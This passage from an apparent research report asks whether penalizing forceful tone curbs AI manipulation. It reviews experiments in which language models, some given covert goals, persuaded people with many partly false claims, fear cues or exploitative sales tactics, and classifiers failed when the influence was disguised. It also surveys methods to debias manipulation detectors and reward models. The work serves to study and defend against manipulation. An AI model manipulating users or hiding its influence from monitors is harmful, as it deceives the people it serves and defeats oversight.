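| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, especially a missing step. Missing steps were already the hardest flaw to notice. People flagged 39% of the explanations with a missing step, compared with 69% of those with a contradiction. The flat boiler sales pitch also misleads by omission, so the effect of confident wording on missing steps is the best evidence that tone can help such a message succeed.

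The percentages for each tone appear to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones, because people flagged 58% of the flawed ones on average, more than any figure in the table. Some of the drop under confident wording may therefore come from people flagging fewer sound explanations. A tone that makes readers suspicious of everything protects them less than one that helps them tell good reasoning from bad, and the published averages don't show which effect a tone has.

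About two-thirds of the gap between confident and hedged wording came from removing certainty markers, and the rest came from adding hedges. This split is rough, because each figure is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. If the split holds, plain statements without hedges give readers most of the benefit.

These figures also allow a guess at s. Suppose harm is proportional to the share of explanations that people fail to flag, and ignore the problem of the sound ones. Neutral wording reduces that share from 59.5% to 53.0%, which removes about 11% of the harm. With a 16% chance of manipulation, M would have to be about 48 times H for the penalty to be worthwhile. If 63% of forceful messages were manipulative, as in the example with equal numbers of manipulative and other messages, M would only have to be about five times H. A crude penalty is therefore much easier to defend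 where manipulation is common, for instance in the output of a model that has already learned to manipulate.

Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust. Readers of hedged explanations reported more errors but accepted the verdict about as often. These results weaken the case for the penalty, since extra scrutiny protects people only if it changes what they believe or do. They also weaken the claim that hedges make readers dismiss good advice, at least for moral judgements where the reader has nothing at stake.

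### What moves people's opinions

If a model's influence came mainly from its tone, s would be large. The biggest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that this influence comes mainly from the number of factual claims the model makes.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on political issues. They randomly assigned one of eight strategies to each conversation and measured opinions on a 100-point scale. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the basic instruction.

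Across the conditions in the experiments, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. Many of the claims were false. Claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate 78% of the time under other strategies but only 62% of the time when it concentrated on facts. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling another model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive. A penalty on tone would leave all these claims in place, true or false.

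A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), examined certainty markers directly. Its experiments compared AI models with several groups of people, including champion debaters, and the models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The models used fewer certainty markers and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce their advantage. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

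Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied. A rapid series of calm, false statistics may therefore be more dangerous than an emotional appeal, and penalizing forceful language might even encourage the use of such statistics.

Neither set of experiments held the claims constant while changing the tone, so neither shows that tone has no effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which extreme words helped explain a language model's advantage over paid human persuaders. Opinions may also respond differently from actions. They cite other work in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. When they had AI compete with professional fundraisers for real donations, the AI raised more,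 and donors rated it higher on both stirring their emotions and giving information. Emotional wording may therefore matter more when seeking a purchase or donation than when trying to change a political view.

### Fear, guilt and changes of belief

In experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues and measured their apparent effect on people. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, first gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Then they either chatted with Gemini for at least five turns or flipped over cards with one-sided information. The researchers gave Gemini a covert goal in every chat. They also instructed it to use manipulative cues in half of the chats and not to deceive in the other half. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition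 or giving up part of their bonus.

Participants were assigned to these groups at random, so comparing the groups is the most reliable way to read the results. In the policy chats, replies were more than three times as likely to contain a manipulative cue when Gemini was instructed to manipulate. Among people who had started on the other side, about 49% changed sides when Gemini had that instruction and 46% when it did not, a difference that was not significant. The cards changed the minds of 31%. Talking to the model therefore changed more minds than the cards did, but the additional cues had little detectable effect.

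In the health chats, by contrast, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of people who switched to the other supplement from 41% to 55%. The researchers counted cues only in the policy chats, so nobody knows whether emotional language, false promises or something else caused the increase.

Akbulut and colleagues also correlated individual cues with outcomes in the policy chats. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations that maligned another group or raised doubts about sources such as the news media. A model can malign a group or raise doubts in calm language. If the correlations reflect causes, a penalty on emotional tone would suppress the less effective cues and might miss the more effective ones.

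These correlations may not be causal. Gemini could have turned to fear and guilt mainly when a person kept disagreeing, in which case the resistance led to the appeals rather than resulting from them. Some policies may also both invite appeals to fear and be hard to change people's minds about. The researchers did not correct their significance tests for the number of correlations they examined, and they revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The fear cue covers only exaggerated or invented dangers, so its correlation does not apply to accurate warnings.

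Outside AI, psychology experiments on fear appeals do show an effect. The meta-analysis *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled 127 articles covering more than 27,000 people. It found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which means the typical recipient was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message explained what to do about the danger and when people needed to act only once.

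The evidence for vividness is weaker. In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), Taylor and Thompson reviewed earlier experiments and found little sign that vivid wording generally influences people more than plain wording. The main exception was that individual case histories tended to outweigh statistics, which is also when concrete imagery is most likely to mislead, as in the earlier medicine example.

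### What honest messages lose

Fear appeals work for honest writers as well as dishonest ones, so H, the harm of flattening an honest message, can involve more than lost eloquence. Fear is most effective when a message tells people what to do and they need to do it only once, and the forceful boiler warning meets both conditions. If a hedged version persuades even a few families to wait until morning, people could die. When H is as large as M, the harm of a manipulative message, the penalty cannot do more good than harm unless more than half of forceful messages are manipulative, even if flattening removes all the harm of manipulation.

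Most of that harm comes from hedging rather than plain wording. The plain, unhedged warning from the previous section still states frightening facts, whereas "The gas may perhaps pose some risk" makes a weaker claim. A penalty that removes "clearly" and "frightening" therefore does less harm than one that also encourages "may" and "perhaps". A classifier that gives hedged text the lowest manipulation scores encourages those words.

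Hedging everything also hides how confident the model is. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 of them 95% likely to be right and 50 of them 60% likely. If it hedges them all the same way, a reader who knows its record can only treat each answer as 77.5% likely to be right. A reader who needs 80% confidence before acting will ignore all 100, including the 50 strong answers, of which 47 or 48 are correct. If the model hedged only the weaker answers, the reader could act on the strong ones. Using certainty markers indiscriminately loses the same information, so it makes sense to penalize unjustified confidence, but penalizing all confidence replaces one kind of miscalibration with another.

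Hedges may also give readers an excuse to reject a conclusion they dislike. In an experiment by Park and colleagues, 4% of participants reported an error in sound reasoning when it led to the verdict most people would accept, compared with 27% when it led to the opposite verdict. The researchers had checked that the reasoning contained none of the experiment's planted errors. Some participants seem to have treated a conclusion they rejected as proof of a mistake. It is unknown whether hedging makes this worse, because the published results for sound explanations are not broken down by both tone and verdict.

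### What developers ask of their models

The documents AI companies publish on how their models should behave offer another way to judge the penalty. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have. It allows emotional appeals on a condition much like the one philosophers of manipulation propose. To change people's minds, Claude may appeal to emotions or self-interest "in ways that are accurate and relevant", but may not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

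Anthropic asks Claude to sound neither more nor less certain than it is. It calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate someone "epistemic cowardice" and counts them as a breach of honesty. It also warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. By these standards, the flat boiler warning is a small failure because it understates the evidence.

Anthropic also forbids creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. This covers the flat sales pitch, which a penalty on tone would miss. One of its examples shows that a reply can be both emotional and accurate. A person whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't simply say no, but it can point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the owner's grief shows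 how much they cared. A classifier that counts emotion words might score this reply as more manipulative than a cold one or a short, false reassurance.

When a user asks for a persuasive essay, Anthropic does not regard it as Claude's sincere claim, so its one-sided arguments are not lies. A penalty applied to every kind of output would make these essays flatter too, even though the reader who asked for one knows it is meant to persuade.

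OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI summarised the default style in the February 2025 version as warm, empathetic and helpful. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists that version's rules, which include not lying, not being sycophantic and expressing uncertainty. The last of these is only a guideline, so it has less force than the rule against lying. Warmth usually requires some emotional language, so a broad penalty on emotion words would conflict with both this default style and Anthropic's rule on relevant emotional appeals.

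## What makes a classifier judge the argument and not its tone?

A developer can reduce a classifier's reliance on tone by changing how people label the examples, how the examples are selected, or how the model is trained, by editing the trained model, or by changing how it judges a new text. Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on fake-news detectors and reward models, so applying the results to manipulation classifiers is an inference.

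### Labels that compare the tone with the facts

Under many label definitions, annotators judge only whether a message stirs up fear or presses for a quick decision. With a better annotation form, they would also judge whether the danger, the deadline and the writer's evidence justify the tone. They would check for omitted facts too, because some messages, like the boiler sales pitch, have no forceful words to assess.

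To judge a message's argument, annotators need facts such as an alarm reading, an engineer's report or a shop's prices. They also need a "cannot tell" option, because without one they may judge by tone. Texts collected from the internet rarely come with such facts, so dataset builders can write the facts first and then have people or language models write honest and manipulative messages about them.

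Jiang and colleagues built their customer-service data in a similar way. Before giving an assistant a sales goal, they asked the same model 20 times which of two options it would recommend. They kept a scenario only if at least 80% of the clear answers agreed, and made the other option the sales goal, so they knew what the model would have advised without the goal. The labels depended on how a reply used the customer's situation. Telling customers to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund because they were short of money counted as exploitation, but sympathising with them or explaining the costs did not.

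Such labels are harder to assign, but people can still do it. Two people labelled 300 of the replies, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.90 on whether a reply pushed the sales goal and 0.69 on whether it exploited the customer.

Better labels alone do not stop a classifier from relying on tone. If most of the messages in a dataset that stoke unjustified fear are forceful and most of the honest ones are flat, tone still predicts the label.

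### Adding the scarce cases

To weaken that association, a developer needs more messages that are forceful but honest, or calm but manipulative. One source is counterfactual rewriting, which changes one property of an existing text and keeps the rest. A writer can change only the argument so that the label changes, or change only the tone and keep the label. *Stance Detection in Prediction Markets* (2026) credits Kaushik and colleagues with showing in 2020 that small edits that flip the label can make models rely less on surface features.

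Reweighting takes less work. It makes rare examples count for more during training. In the earlier calculation, 400 of the 500 manipulative messages were forceful and 100 were flat, while 100 of the 500 honest messages were forceful and 400 were flat. If each message in the two groups of 400 has a weight of 0.625 and each message in the two groups of 100 has a weight of 2.5, every group has a total weight of 250. Forceful wording is then equally common in both classes, and its log-odds are ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0.

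The verdict now follows the content judgement, which is right 70% of the time. The forceful boiler warning's log-odds fall from 0.539 to −0.847, which lowers its score from 0.63 to 0.30, so it passes. The flat sales pitch's score rises from 0.37 to 0.70, so the classifier flags it.

| Messages | Share flagged before balancing | Share flagged after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Forceful, manipulative | 100% | 70% |
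| Flat, manipulative | 0% | 70% |
| Forceful, honest | 100% | 30% |
| Flat, honest | 0% | 30% |

After balancing, accuracy on messages like those in the original training set falls from 80% to 70% and the false-positive rate rises from 20% to 30%, because tone predicted the label in those messages. A developer who tests only on such messages will conclude that balancing made the classifier worse.

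Reweighting also adds no new examples. If a dataset has only five honest forceful messages, giving them more weight may just lead the model to memorise them. New examples are better. Jiang and colleagues' classifiers for detecting an operator's hidden influence had failed when operators told the assistants to disguise it. When the team trained them on the same number of replies but included some with disguised goals, the ranking measure (where guessing scores 50%) rose from 53.3% to 84.3% on disguised replies from models absent from the training data. It fell by less than two points on the other replies.

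The added examples had to resemble the cases the classifier would judge. When they included no disguised goals, the score on disguised replies from familiar models stayed at 59.5%. It rose to 81.7% when they included two other kinds of disguise, a caring friend's tone and a bare list of facts. A manipulation classifier may likewise need examples of several kinds of calm manipulation, such as omission, false reassurance and misleading statistics.

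Training on bad rewrites can make a classifier less accurate. *Macro* (2026) compared several ways of generating counterfactual examples for text classifiers. Adding examples from one weaker method lowered accuracy on both test datasets, by 0.8% and 2.2%, while examples from the best method raised it on both. Even small edits can change the correct label, as six out of 100 did when Ravuru and Srivastava had a reviewer check edits that a language model had already approved. Rewriting a whole message to change its tone gives a model more opportunities to alter a claim. *Stance Detection in Prediction Markets* also reports that gains consistently shrink or reverse beyond a certain number of added examples, which varies by subject.

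### Training on the hardest cases

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do badly on a small group if it does well on a large one. Worst-group training minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over g of L(g, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, g for a group such as honest forceful messages, and L(g, θ) for the average loss in that group. In the worked example, ordinary training gives an average loss of 0.447 over all messages but 1.40 for honest forceful ones, twice the loss from always answering 50%. Worst-group training brings the average loss in each of the four groups to 0.611. It produces the same classifier here as balancing without requiring the developer to choose the balancing weights, but the developer must still know which group each text belongs to.

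*MANTIS*, published in October 2026, offers a method that needs no groups. A language model first makes six versions of every training article, two for each of the changes described earlier, in style, emotion and framing. At each training step, the program measures the detector's loss on all six versions and selects the highest. It then minimises

λ × (loss on the original) + (1 − λ) × (loss on the worst rewrite),

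where λ is between 0.71 and 0.75. Once trained, the detector judges new articles directly, without rewriting them.

The researchers tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B on true and false news. They counted how many initially correct verdicts became wrong under at least one of three changes, to style, emotion or framing.

| Training | Political stories | Celebrity stories |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 46.2% | 34.9% |
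| Original articles | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Originals and random rewrites | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Originals and worst rewrites | 7.5% | 5.1% |

Ordinary training on the original articles produced most of the improvement. On the celebrity stories, adding random rewrites helped very little, but adding the worst rewrites made a clear difference. On the political test set, which had only 90 stories, training with the worst rewrites and training without rewrites differed by about four stories.

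Selecting the worst rewrite could also select rewrites that change the facts. In the human check of these rewrites, two of 60 had changed a factual claim. If that rate is typical and the errors are independent, about 18% of articles have at least one altered version among their six. If a rewrite makes a true story false, it still carries the label "true", so a good detector will have a high loss on it, and training will push the detector towards the wrong answer.

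Stable verdicts can also be wrong. When the detector was trained only in English and tested on Chinese news, the three changes overturned 19% of its correct verdicts, compared with 29% for an earlier method, but the detector classified only 61% of the original articles correctly.

A detector that withstands one set of rewrites may fail on another. SheepDog, an earlier detector trained on rewrites in several tones, was 76% accurate on celebrity stories rewritten with the emotional changes in *MANTIS*. When Tahmasebi and colleagues tested it on neutral versions of stories from the same collection, it was 52% accurate, because it labelled 93% of the true stories fake. Different models wrote the two sets of rewrites, so developers should test a remedy on rewrites from more than one model.

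Another study from October 2026 gave a detector background information that did not change with the tone. Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, asked GPT-4o for "extra information" about each original article. They then tested the detector on joyful, happy, angry and sad rewrites of the article, together with this explanation. A learned gate g, between 0 and 1, controlled how much of the explanation to use:

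combined representation = g × (article with explanation) + (1 − g) × (article alone).

On three news collections, the detector's average accuracy was 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than SheepDog's on the emotional versions and 0.8 to 1.8 points higher on the original articles. The explanations therefore seem to have made the detector slightly more accurate overall without making it less sensitive to emotion.

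The gate did matter, since on one collection removing it and a related part of the training lowered accuracy on the emotional versions below SheepDog's. The explanations had a more basic weakness. GPT-4o wrote them from the article alone and nobody checked them against other sources, so an explanation of a false story may repeat the falsehood. In real use, a detector would also often receive only the emotional version, not the original article that these explanations were based on.

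### Removing tone from a model's activations

A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers called activations. If a change of tone always shifts these numbers in roughly the same direction, a developer can remove that direction without retraining the model. Fein and colleagues did this with reward models. They first averaged the activations for texts with and without a feature, then took the difference:

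p = (h₊ − h₋) / ‖h₊ − h₋‖.

- h₊ is the average for texts with the feature, such as forceful messages.
- h₋ is the average for texts without it, such as flat versions of the same messages.
- ‖h₊ − h₋‖ is the length of the difference, and dividing by it gives p a length of 1.

They then subtracted this direction from the activations h of each new text:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

The product p · h measures how far the text's activation h lies along the direction p, and α sets how much of that component to remove. If h is (3, 4), p is (1, 0) and α is 1, the result is (0, 4). When α is 1, two messages whose activations differ only along p get the same score.

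After Fein and colleagues removed the direction for phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure", all five of their reward models penalised hedges less. The models still preferred direct answers on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, but they preferred hedged answers where they ranked them incorrectly. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The method also reduced bias related to an answer's length and, in some models, its position.

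Stated confidence was harder to correct. The researchers measured the correlation between each model's preference for a low, medium or high confidence label and whether its answer was right. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The directions seem to have carried useful information in the second model. Removing only half of them left its correlation unchanged.

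The method failed on sycophancy. Even on questions they could answer correctly on their own, the reward models preferred a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without making the models less likely to agree with correct suggestions or causing other harm. Whether agreement is good depends on whether the user is right, just as whether fear is legitimate depends on whether the danger is real. The method may therefore also fail on fear in manipulation classifiers, although nobody appears to have tested this.

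Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edited the last step of a reward model, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. In such a model, removing a direction from the weights w has the same effect on the score as removing it from the activations:

w · (h − (p · h)p) = (w − (p · w)p) · h.

The two methods differ mainly in how they find and choose directions. Liu and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise attributes such as length, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They then looked for the direction in which the activations varied with each attribute. For a new dataset, their program selects the attributes that most affect the scores, without needing labels that show which answers are better.

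Combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three tests of bias. The largest gain was on pairs in which style conflicted with people's preferences, but accuracy there rose only from 33% to 51%, about the same as guessing.

Liu and colleagues also trained two language models with one of the edited reward models. Both became less wordy and less sycophantic than when trained with the unedited version, with no meaningful loss of quality. This does not necessarily contradict Fein and colleagues, because a lower rate of sycophancy could also mean that a model agrees less often with users who are right. The test also did not measure hedging or unjustified confidence. Training can shift a model towards whatever behaviour the corrected reward model still scores highly, so developers should check the trained model's answers for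 such changes.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes CIRM, a method that finds neurons whose activity correlates with answer length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks or bold text. It then holds those neurons at their median values while the reward model scores an answer. This altered less than 2% of the neurons and had little effect. Exclamation marks are the closest of the five features to forceful language. On pairs where the better answer had fewer of them, one model's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.2% and the other's stayed at 85.6%.

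Most of the neurons CIRM identified were in the early layers, which fits the idea that a model can detect such features without following the argument. BiasReducer is more relevant to tone because it covers confidence and hedging. Its gains were also larger, though the two studies used different tests. Neither method targeted fear, urgency or imagery.

### Judging in steps

Instead of changing the model, a developer can have an LLM judge analyse the argument before the tone:

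1. List the factual claims, including those that emotive words convey. "Deadly", for example, becomes "this can kill people".
2. Restate the claims in neutral language.
3. Check each one against records or reliable sources, and mark it true, false or unverified.
4. Decide whether the true claims support the recommended action, and whether an important fact is missing.
5. Return to the original wording and ask whether its fear, urgency and certainty go beyond what the evidence supports, and whether the writer is adding pressure, as in "I will never forgive you".

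The forceful boiler warning passes the third step because the alarm reading is confirmed, and it passes the fifth because its urgency fits the danger. The forceful sales pitch fails the third step because the judge finds no leak or deadline to justify the fear. The flat sales pitch passes the third step, but it fails the fourth if the judge has the engineer's report.

No published experiment appears to have tested this whole procedure on manipulation. Tahmasebi and colleagues tested the neutral restatement in their AdSent system, which rewrites every news story in a neutral tone and then judges it without checking its claims against outside sources. On neutral versions of 90 political stories, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 11% of the true stories and missed 64% of the false ones before it was trained for the task. After training on neutral stories, it wrongly flagged 9% and missed 16%. Removing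 the tone was therefore not enough, and the model also had to learn what else to look for.

Jiang and colleagues' labelling method offers some indirect evidence for asking narrower questions. They used two language models to check first whether a reply pushed the sales goal, then whether each sentence used the customer's situation as leverage. When the two models' labels agreed with each other and the two human annotators' labels did too, the models' exploitation labels matched the human ones 96% of the time. Newer models given a single general question averaged about 62% accuracy. But the labelling models were also given the sales goal, and the 96% excludes disputed cases, so the separate steps may explain only part of the difference.

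Each step can also introduce errors. If each of the five is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right for only 59% of messages. Not every error changes the verdict, but a claim lost in the first step never gets checked. The extra steps also take more processor time. In the Chinese news test in *MANTIS*, AdSent used 14.0 hours, while a detector that did not rewrite the stories used 0.17 hours.

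### When the tone is part of the evidence

Any method that removes tone risks removing evidence of manipulation, because detecting exaggeration requires comparing the tone with the danger. A judge given only a neutral restatement cannot make that comparison, so the last step of the procedure returns to the original wording.

Removing tone from a model's activations may do less damage than removing it from the text, because by the last layer the model may already have compared the tone with the danger and stored the result in a different direction from tone itself. Balancing the data carries less risk of such damage, because the tone stays in the text and the classifier can still learn that alarm suits a serious danger but not a trivial one. For manipulation, balanced data with labels for justified and unjustified tone therefore seems a better starting point than removing tone, though no published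 experiment appears to have compared the two.

No remedy can supply facts the classifier lacks. If the classifier sees only the message, no remedy will help it tell the shops' real midnight deadlines from the false ones, and restating a deadline neutrally does not make it easier to check.

More context can solve this problem, as it did when Jiang and colleagues gave a classifier the customer's message as well as the reply. They also suggest that platforms could require businesses to register their assistants' commercial goals, so auditors would not have to infer those goals from the wording. A shop could provide its price history for the same purpose.

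Developers who train models in simulated conversations often write the scenario themselves, so they can give the manipulation classifier the true alarm reading, the real deadline and the assistant's hidden goal, even if the simulated user never sees them. Many of those facts will be missing once the model is talking to real people.
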